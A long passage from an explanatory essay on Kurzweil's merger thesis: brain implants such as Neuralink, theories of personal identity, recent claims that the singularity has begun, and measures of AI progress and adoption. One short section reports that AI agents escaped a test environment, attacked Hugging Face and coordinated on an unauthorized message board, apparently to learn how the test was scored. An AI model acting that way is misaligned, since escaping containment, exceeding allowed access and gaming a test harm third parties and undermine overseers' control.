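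The first implant partly failed when some of its threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain within weeks, which slowed his cursor, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only about 15 percent of his electrodes kept working, and that about 400 of the 1,024 gave signals in the second patient. Yet after Neuralink changed its software, Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second using only his working electrodes, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

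Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, and a man it calls Nick had passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, reports that some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Signals were better in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh. Santhosh (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* that the company told Reuters it had recorded no serious harm from the device.

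In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage testing that can lead to a request to sell a device. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink then had "30+" participants, only about ten more than in January, although Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*.

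Nearly all these results come from Neuralink. In December 2026, a critic who writes as The Drey Dossier complained that the company still hadn't published its promised peer-reviewed paper on its human trials. Still, patients do seem to benefit. People who could not move their arms can now play games, study and work on a computer.

### Neuralink's rivals

University researchers had good results with far fewer electrodes. In a 2017 Stanford study, three paralysed volunteers with at most about 200 electrodes each scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. In 2023 another Stanford team turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode the speech of a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. The team got about 97 percent of the words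 right, but more slowly.

Synchron, another American company, has come closest to Kurzweil's route through the blood vessels. Surgeons thread its device, a mesh tube, through a vein in the neck until it rests beside the motor cortex. By 2025 ten people had received one. The tube has only 16 electrodes and records from outside the brain tissue, so its signals are weaker and users mostly choose from menus instead of steering a cursor freely.

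A third company, Paradromics, claims in *Think Fast* that its device achieved more than 200 bits per second, over twenty times Neuralink's first reported results. The company played sounds to sheep and measured how much its device could tell about the sounds from activity in the part of the brain that handles hearing. The figure isn't comparable with a person's control of a cursor, because the sheep weren't choosing anything. Paradromics makes a stronger point when it notes that Neuralink's 4 to 10 bits per second is similar to what university devices with up to 256 electrodes have achieved.

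None of these human systems writes thoughts into the brain, which Kurzweil's cloud link would also have to do. In 2021 a Spanish team reported that a blind woman could recognize simple shapes and some letters when it stimulated her visual cortex through about a hundred electrodes. That is still far from adding an idea to someone's mind. Researchers know roughly where to stimulate the visual cortex to produce a spot of light, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to convey a particular idea.

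### Merge Labs and Subsense

Investors and executives in Silicon Valley have adopted Kurzweil's word "merge." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his December 2017 essay *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were shaping what people do and feel.

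Altman thought that two species competing to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for. But he used the term very loosely, writing that it could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Someone with a chatbot for a friend still has a separate mind, and it is hard to see how the friendship alone would remove the conflict he feared.

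Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. The company wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to carry the signals by methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain without wires. At its launch, it described a long research programme and had no results in people to report. The funding shows interest in the idea but is little evidence that it will work.

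In September 2026, Kurzweil himself became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old startup in Palo Alto that has raised $27 million. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has so far experimented on mice, and the cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up.

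Subsense's particles are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots. They don't need an engine or a computer, because the cap would perform most of those functions. This avoids many of Jones's objections to gears. Subsense would still have to get enough particles to the right neurons, tell one neuron's signal from another's through the skull, and remove the particles if something goes wrong.

Kurzweil's reasons for wanting the device are partly practical. At the launch he said the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) he complains of losing his phone in the bathroom. He also says the ultimate goal is to speed up the brain, which would take far more than connecting a phone to it.

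### How long until a million connections?

Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million takes about 10 doublings, and going to ten million takes about 13. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. At that rate, a million electrodes are about 73 years away and ten million are about 98 years away.

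Implants in people have improved a little faster. In 2004 the first person to control a cursor with an implant of this general kind had 96 electrodes, and twenty years later Arbaugh had 1,024. That is one doubling every 5.9 years. At that rate, reaching a million connections would take another 58 years, and reaching ten million would take 78. A trend drawn from only two points is weak, much like Nordmann's example of typing speeds, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's prediction for the 2030s.

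Neuralink still uses about 1,000 electrodes and plans to move to 3,000. To reach a million by the end of 2039, the number would have to double about every sixteen months from now on, and to reach ten million, every year. Sixteen months is also the doubling time Kurzweil gives for computing power per dollar. His date would make sense if brain implants improved as fast as computers, but for decades they have improved several times more slowly. Unlike computer chips, implants have to survive in living tissue, and each new model needs a clinical trial.

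The number of electrodes can also differ from the number of neurons they record. One electrode may pick up several neurons or, like most of Arbaugh's, none. Starting from the 400 electrodes that worked in the second patient would add about ten years to the estimate based on the 7.4-year doubling. Even a working electrode may not always be in use. In December 2025, researchers at Columbia University and their partners described a thin chip, tested in pigs and monkeys, that has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time.

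The same chip shows how a new method could break the trend. It lies on the surface of the brain and has 64 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's implant. In 2021 a team at Rockefeller University used a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, far more than the trend would have predicted. But the team had to replace part of the skull with a window and use mice whose neurons light up when active, and it could take only about two readings per second. Kurzweil needs a breakthrough of this size that works in people, in both directions, and without surgery.

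Kurzweil's book cites a programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aimed to read from a million neurons and stimulate 100,000. DARPA paid a team at Brown University to develop "neurograins", wireless chips the size of a grain of sand. In 2021 the team reported testing 48 of them in a rat.

### Ten bits a second

More connections might not make people think or communicate much faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist produces about ten characters per second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second.

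Zheng and Meister found similar rates for quite different skills. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded studies it for about 5.5 seconds first, which comes to about 12 bits per second. Some tasks, such as reading, give several times more, so ten bits per second is only a rough figure. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain keeps so little of this, but suggest that it can follow only one train of thought at a time.

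Zheng and Meister concluded that with Neuralink, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, Musk predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Two years later, his patients' best results were still a little over 10, about the same as for someone using a mouse by hand. By October 2026, according to Tesla Mag, he was promising to beat the fastest speech and typing within a few years, which by Zheng and Meister's method would mean a few dozen bits per second.

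This fits their estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the software that interprets the signals may be limiting users. Neuralink's next target, speech at 140 words per minute, won't settle the matter either, because it comes to only about 12 bits per second. If someone with an implant reached 100 bits per second on a task that required real choices, that would cast serious doubt on the estimate.

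Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected in 2025 to what Zheng and Meister count, arguing that the brain does far more than make deliberate choices. Someone who types while standing is also controlling dozens of muscles and correcting for every sway, and hardly any of this appears in the text. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it gives less support to Musk's goal of faster communication, because people don't need to send a computer the information they use to keep their balance.

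Kurzweil has a better reply, because he mainly wants to add to the neocortex rather than get messages out faster. The parts of a brain exchange far more information than the person ever expresses. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, yet a person types at only 10 bits per second. People's slow output therefore doesn't show that a slow link would be enough to join a brain to a machine. If those fibres are a guide, it might take even more connections than Kurzweil estimates.

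The link would also need to carry signals that both the brain and the computer could interpret. The two halves of a brain develop together, while a simulated cortex would have to learn to work with an adult brain that had developed without it. The brain might adapt, as it does when people learn to use a cursor or hear through a cochlear implant, but neither skill involves sharing thoughts. If the machine did most of the thinking while the person still made deliberate choices at about 10 bits per second, the person might contribute very little. Whether anyone would survive such a change as the same person is a separate question.

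## Would a merged person still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with machines could die in the process without anyone noticing. She argues this in her book *Artificial You* (2019) and in an extract published in Nautilus, *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). Her argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates, because even if engineers built every device he predicts, the people who used them to merge might not survive.

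She argues that if machines can't be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain that produce consciousness with microchips would stop having experiences, although the body would go on walking and talking. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. If chips can support consciousness, the person who remains after enough changes would be conscious but may be somebody else. She adds that nobody choosing an enhancement can tell how much change is too much, so people might end their lives "unbeknownst to them". Whether a zombie or a different person, the successor would say that all had gone well, as an uploaded copy would, so later patients couldn't learn from earlier ones.

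### Consciousness in a chip

Schneider hopes that experiments can at least settle whether chips support consciousness. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes her "chip test", in which surgeons replace a small piece of brain tissue with a chip and ask the patient what has changed. According to *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, one failure would reveal little, but failures with every kind of chip would suggest that no machine can be conscious.

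Schneider's test works only if a patient who had lost some experience could say so. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), drawn from a 2010 paper, David Chalmers imagines chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so the patient would say the same things and pass the test whether or not she was still conscious.

Chalmers thinks a merged person would still be the same person. He imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, but he finds it hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end it. Or it might fade, so that halfway through she sees only in black and white. She would still sort red apples from green ones and insist that her colours were as bright as ever, so she would be badly wrong about her own experience while her mind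 otherwise worked perfectly. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that her consciousness would probably last throughout.

People sometimes make mistakes of this kind. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. But they also walk into furniture, and doctors can find the damage that causes the mistake, while Chalmers's hypothetical patient behaves normally. His argument seems fairly strong if engineers can build chips that perfectly replicate what neurons do. Engineers can't build such chips if neurons do something that no computer can calculate.

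Even a conscious successor might not be the same person. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead.

### Four theories of what a person is

Philosophers have four main theories about what makes someone the same person over time. According to one, a person is a particular living body or brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Personal Identity* associates versions of this theory with Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon and reports that the theory has been gaining supporters.

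John Locke proposed in 1694 that memory makes someone the same person over time. Later versions of this psychological theory add beliefs and character. Kurzweil holds a modern form that Schneider calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information that could exist in a brain or a computer. Other philosophers believe that a person is an immaterial soul. David Hume and many Buddhists have denied that there is any lasting self. In their view, there is only a series of thoughts and impressions that people call "I" for convenience.

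| What a person is | Implant added to a whole brain | Gradual replacement of the brain | Scanned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body or brain | Survives | Dies at some point | Someone else |
| A psychological pattern | Survives if memories and character do | Survives | The same person, unless the theory has a rule against copies |
| A soul | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul stays | Someone else, unless the soul moves |
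| No lasting self | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die |

Professional philosophers are divided about personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favoured a psychological theory and 17 percent a biological one. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 percent said the traveller survives and 31 percent said the traveller dies. A repeat of the survey in 2020 included a question about uploading, and more than half said that the uploaded person dies.

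These theories disagree about which changes a person would survive. If she is her brain, she can add devices to it but would not survive its replacement. She could survive even the replacement of her whole brain with perfect chips if she is instead her memories and character, but then she might not survive an added device that changes her personality. The brain theory therefore rules out surviving Kurzweil's uploading, but it gives less reason than his own theory to worry about the simulated layers of neocortex that he expects people to add first.

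Turner and Schneider advise people to add to healthy brain tissue rather than replace it. They admit that a very large addition might still end the original person's existence.

### Kurzweil's "You 2"

Kurzweil has denied since at least 2002 that a perfect copy of someone would be that person, although his talk of patterns suggests that it would be. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) imagined that someone scanned him in his sleep, built a copy called Ray 2, and told him in the morning that they wouldn't need his old body. He would object, because he would still be there, so copying him and then destroying the original would be the end of him. But replacing his brain gradually would have the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so gradual replacement "also means the end of me". He did not resolve the puzzle this raised, which was that his body is always replacing its molecules, so by the same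 reasoning someone else was constantly taking his place.

Ten years later he reached the opposite conclusion about gradual replacement. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, an extract from his book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2012) describes a duplicate made from a full brain scan. He calls it "You 2", a name he also gives to the software imitation. The duplicate is conscious but is someone else. In a second thought experiment, surgeons replace one small part of a brain, much as they already fit cochlear implants, and the patient is plainly the same person. They continue until they have replaced every part, and at no stage are there two people.

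Kurzweil admits that the patient ends up equivalent to You 2. He still thinks the patient survives, because people already survive the natural replacement of their molecules, just as a river remains the same river while water flows through it.

Kurzweil exaggerates when he says that people are "completely replaced in a matter of months". Researchers in Stockholm dated the DNA in neurons of the human cortex, using carbon that nuclear bomb tests had released into the air, and found that it was about as old as the person. Most of a neuron's other molecules are replaced, so the comparison with a river is roughly fair. But a living neuron replaces its own parts with more of the same, whereas a surgeon who installs a chip in its place destroys it. Someone who believes that she is a living brain can therefore accept the turnover of her molecules and still object to the chip.

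The copy, which Kurzweil calls You 2, is the harder problem. Kurzweil repeats the argument in his 2024 book. Bauer (2025) points out in *The Problem of Smith* that copying and gradual replacement both preserve the pattern, so if only gradual replacement preserves the person, a person must be more than a pattern. Bauer, who defends the traditional Christian view, says the additional element is a soul, which nobody can duplicate.

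Bauer is right that the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person, but something other than a soul could be missing. Schneider considers one candidate, an unbroken path through space and time. The man who leaves the scanner is on the same path as the man who entered it, while his copy begins somewhere else. A soul would also be little help in telling which man is Smith, because in Bauer's own example three men wake up with Smith's memories, and each would be equally sure that he had Smith's soul.

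If Kurzweil adds this requirement, he can no longer count uploading by scan as a way to survive. Schneider notes that a company selling such scans would have to admit that its customers wouldn't become immortal. The nanobot scan Kurzweil described in 2005 would produce a You 2, and any simulation of the father he hopes to bring back would, it seems, also be a copy.

### One percent a year

Suppose surgeons replace one percent of Ruth's brain with perfect chips every year, starting when she is thirty. By age 130 she has no biological brain left. Chalmers uses nearly the same example, with one percent a month. Suppose also that a technician has kept all the removed pieces alive and joins them into a working brain in a new body. Thomas Hobbes added a similar twist in 1655 to the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank.

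Four claims about this story all look reasonable:

1. Replacing one percent of a brain with perfect chips doesn't end anyone's life.
2. If Ruth is the same person after each operation as before it, she is the same person after all of them.
3. Anyone who puts the original pieces of a brain back together in working order brings back its owner.
4. One person can't be two people at once.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the woman with the chips is Ruth. Claim 3 implies that the woman with the rebuilt brain is also Ruth. But they can't both be Ruth if claim 4 is true, so at least one of the four claims is false.

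Kurzweil must give up claim 3. This is fairly easy if surgeons replace one percent of the brain a year, because the brain rebuilt from the removed pieces would be in a poor state. The piece they removed when Ruth was thirty contains nothing from her later life, and by the time she was eighty, half of her brain was chips. The woman with the rebuilt brain might remember Ruth's youth quite well, but less and less of each later decade.

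But Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing a brain over years and over hours. At one percent an hour, all the pieces would come from practically the same Ruth, and in just over four days there would be two women with her memories. Kurzweil would have to tell the woman with Ruth's original brain that she was the copy. His thought experiment about You 2 was persuasive partly because the person who objected to being thrown away still had the original brain, and for the same reason it is hard to believe that this woman is the copy.

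Someone who thinks that Ruth is her brain must give up claim 1 and say that one of the operations killed her or that she died gradually. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, used a similar example against patternism. She argued that a patient with 100 percent artificial neurons resembles a mere replica, that a patient with one percent is clearly the original, and that it would be absurd to pick a percentage at which the original becomes a replica. This objection is weaker than it looks, because supporters of the brain theory can't say exactly how much of a brain must remain either. Some men are bald even though no single hair separates the bald from those with hair. Survival might also lack a sharp boundary, although Chalmers finds the idea counterintuitive.

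People who believe in souls can reject claim 1 or claim 3 but have no way of finding out which is false. Those who deny that a lasting self exists would say that a full description of both women leaves nothing to discover about which is Ruth.

### Parfit on what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons who transplant the two halves of one person's brain into different bodies. If only one half survived, many people would say that the patient had survived with it. If both halves survived, neither new person would have a better claim to be the patient, and they couldn't both be the patient. But it would be odd if a second success made the operation as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters instead. It consists of the overlapping memories, intentions and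 character traits that connect one stage of a life to the next, and it can connect one person to more than one later person.

Chalmers thinks the best reply for people who are optimistic about uploading is that Ruth continues as both women, in the sense that matters, without being identical to either. This reply wouldn't settle which of the two women owns her house.

Parfit's view also weakens an example that Schneider takes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005). Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan he finds to his horror that he is still in the scanner and still ill. Schneider concludes that the android is only a replica. But if Jake's life has branched, one of his two successors would still climb out of the scanner disappointed while the other woke up cured, so his disappointment doesn't show which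 theory is right.

Even so, Parfit's view is hard to live by, because few people could believe what it implies about their own death. If continuity is all that matters, Kurzweil has little reason to object when someone wants to dispose of his old body after making Ray 2, and Jake has little reason to mind dying.

Chalmers is inclined to think that someone could survive an upload that destroyed the brain all at once, but he is unsure and would hesitate to try it. He is more confident about gradual uploading and would happily choose it over an ageing body. His best argument for it is that a person who stays awake throughout would have a single, unbroken stream of consciousness. An opponent of instant uploading can accept this and reply that the intermediate stages keep the person in existence, so someone could survive gradual replacement even if being copied would kill them.

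Since experts disagree this much, Turner and Schneider want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute. They compare this to the counselling patients receive before genetic tests. The rule seems sensible for anything that replaces brain tissue, although counsellors couldn't estimate the risk of becoming someone else as they can the risk of infection.

### Implants and growing up

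Most of these dangers don't apply to a modest implant. Copying is a problem only when someone duplicates or rebuilds a brain, and the zombie problem arises only when chips replace tissue that produces consciousness. An implant like Noland Arbaugh's only reads signals, so it raises neither problem. None of the four theories gives any reason to think he became someone else.

Schneider argued in 2008 that even a mild enhancement, such as deleting a few memories to get rid of bad chess habits, might not be safe. She relied on Thomas Reid's 1785 objection to Locke's theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. In Reid's example, a general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. On Locke's theory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy, which is impossible.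 Supporters of the theory usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. The general is then the same person as the boy, and the chess player survives the enhancement, but someone could also change completely and still survive, as long as each step was small.

A woman of seventy may remember almost nothing about being four, and her beliefs and abilities have changed, but nobody thinks the child died. Chalmers argues that if gradual uploading kills people, the everyday replacement of matter in their brains may be killing them too. At a 2009 conference covered by Playboy, he said that waking each morning is "a bit like the commencement of a new person", and that this is good enough. Schneider's warning about "too many changes" would therefore also apply to growing up, unless something makes a merger different.

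Kurzweil's merger might differ from natural changes to the mind because it would happen much faster. Schneider suggested in 2008 that patternists could count an enhancement as safe if it imitates the way brains change naturally, but she doubted that radical enhancements would qualify. Kurzweil's millionfold expansion of the mind would take nearly 1,400 steps of one percent each, or one every four days between 2030 and 2045, whereas a child has years to get used to new abilities. The first step may also be large, because he expects the non-biological part of the mind to dwarf the brain as soon as the cloud link arrives.

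Someone could merge with machines without being copied or losing a single neuron and still end up with little connection to her earlier self. She might remember her first forty years about as well as most adults remember one afternoon, and care about them as little. On Parfit's view, she would have lost most of what matters in survival.

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed Kurzweil's and Schneider's views on whether people can or should merge with AI. Kurzweil said that humans have always expanded how they think, and called this "the definition of humans". He may be right about humanity, but Schneider is asking about individuals. Humanity could greatly expand its thinking even if no one who began the merger survived it.

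## The claims of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Several people who run technology companies say the singularity has started, though no one has merged with a machine in Kurzweil's sense. Most of them mean that machines have begun to speed up research and business, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's merger.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that researchers now use AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because the systems don't yet rewrite their own code without people. He expected two other feedback loops to help. Profits from AI pay for more data centres, and robots may one day build the factories that make more robots.

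Altman also predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. This prediction has held up fairly well. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that were written by an unreleased model and address more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs.

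In January 2026, Elon Musk said on a podcast with Peter Diamandis that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026), a point of no return after which AI surpasses human intelligence and brings extraordinary abundance. By the end of the month he was more cautious, writing in a post that Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, showed "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's statements are weak evidence either way, because his company xAI had just raised $20 billion when he spoke to Diamandis. Electrek (2026) also points out that in 2024 he had predicted human-level AI by 2025.

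In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Kahn reports that Clark meant a pace of scientific progress that people will struggle to keep up with. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that humanity was "in the foothills".

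Stripe at least offered data, though the figures are its own and cover its own customers. The number of companies incorporated through its service more than doubled, and the typical new customer of 2026 earned 50 percent more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. An analysis of Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the number of larger ones. AI may well make it easier to run a business alone, but counting new firms doesn't show how much more they produce.

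The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, complains that the people making these claims don't define "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and finds that none fits. He had chosen ten tasks to test whether AI matched the best humans, and by his count it could do at most two. He made that count before OpenAI released its mathematical papers, and Clark has since given a loose definition.

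### An attack and what it proved

Altman repeated his claim in July 2026, soon after agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the attack didn't prove the singularity had begun, because the models were trying to complete a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

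A month later METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorized message board. That is much more initiative than Jackson's account suggests. But METR thought the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test was scored, so Jackson still seems right that the agents had not set a purpose of their own.

### What has become of the merger

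Merger is only a small part of these claims. Kahn calls it a "twist" that Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea. Altman mentions it briefly in his essay, where he imagines that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might arrive around 2035. He expects some people to "plug in" and many others to go on living much as they do now. Kahn adds that Altman and Musk both describe an eventual merger as a way to keep superintelligent machines under control.

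In his 2024 book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as the merger of humans and machines. Altman treats the merger as an option that people may take up later, or as a safety measure. In November 2026, Kurzweil was still describing it to Oreskovic as work to be done, so by his definition the singularity has not begun.

Altman has also adopted part of the critics' gradualism. He writes that "wonders become routine" and "the merge happens slowly", which is close to Gibson's point about the Walkman and the iPhone. He also makes the same observation as Kevin Kelly, that an exponential curve always looks flat behind and vertical ahead. Kelly concluded that the singularity was a mirage, while Altman concludes that it is under way and that people will find it manageable.

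If the singularity feels ordinary while it happens, an ordinary-feeling year isn't evidence for or against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that on Altman's view people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Calling the singularity "gentle" also makes it sound safe, but gradual change can still end terribly. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that all will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

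### AI as normal technology

Two months before Altman's essay, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most careful recent version of gradualism in *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, but object to utopian and dystopian writers who treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

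Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as the training of large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a tool that helps programmers write code. People and organizations then adopt the products, which takes longest because they have to change how they work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

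This is why they distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4's bar exam pass showed that the methods had improved, but lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Usage figures can also mislead. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for the AI companies themselves. A hospital must satisfy regulators before it lets a machine diagnose patients, but an AI company can give its engineers a new model as soon as it works. If that speeds up the invention of the next model, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history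 is here* (2026).

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. So they mostly disagree about how soon such a system will arrive, and the speed at which offices adopt chatbots can't settle that question.

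### How fast the systems are improving

The newest evidence comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May.

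Yet Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. The two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 percent as long as before, so the company would move only about 35 percent faster. To double its pace, it would have to remove half of the work. Code is only part of the work, so an 80 percent share of it can matter less than it sounds.

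OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Outside measurements show fast progress, but no break from the trend in 2026. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than forty sets of test problems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that the graph of the index gives him "a sense of vertigo". Epoch finds that progress sped up around April 2024,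 well before the date the Collisons gave their investors.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. This is about eight doublings in three years. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later corrected recent results downwards by up to 20 percent, and other estimates give about four months.

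METR has too few tasks longer than sixteen hours to measure reliably beyond that length, so its figures can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026. A model that fails half the time is also of limited use to anyone who can't easily check its work, and software tasks with a clear right answer are probably easier for AI than most jobs.

The same progress looks quite different on the two measures. Task length has grown exponentially, while Epoch's score has climbed in nearly a straight line since 2024. Neither scale is the natural one for intelligence, so a supporter of Kurzweil and a follower of Vinge's Counterpoint to Moore's Law could each find a graph that supports their view. Task length has doubled about four times as fast as Kurzweil says computing power per dollar does. Cheaper chips can't explain that by themselves, but companies have also spent far more on computing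 and found better training methods.

### How fast firms are using them

Adoption has been slower. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months in a US Census Bureau survey that kept its question unchanged, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The share will reach half of American firms in about 2031 if it keeps rising by half a point a month, or in about 2029 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

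Workers may be adopting AI faster than their employers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites two surveys in which close to half of workers use generative AI in their jobs, though a third survey found a decline. Workers can use a chatbot without their company reorganizing, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, but this kind of use also changes the least about how a company works.

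In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of firms reported any effect on their earnings, little changed from the year before. Both figures rely on managers' own reports. Earnings can also understate the benefit, because competition may force firms to pass savings on to customers.

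These numbers support the argument from electric motors, which worked for decades before factories benefited from them. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, where the people who make the tools are also the first to use them.

### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were transforming the economy, economic statistics should eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years.

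Nordhaus argues that cheap computing alone won't bring this about, because people can't eat the output of an iPhone. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers and materials with computing, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If firms then use 2.4 times as much of it per worker, their spending on computing relative to wages rises 20 percent, and the elasticity is about 1.25. If they use only 1.7 times as much, that spending falls 15 percent, and the elasticity is about 0.8. Spending on computing rises relative to wages only when the elasticity is above 1.

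Below that line, labour becomes the bottleneck and further progress in computing matters less and less. Above it, computing takes over a growing share of production until machines make nearly everything, including more machines. Output is then roughly

Y = cAK

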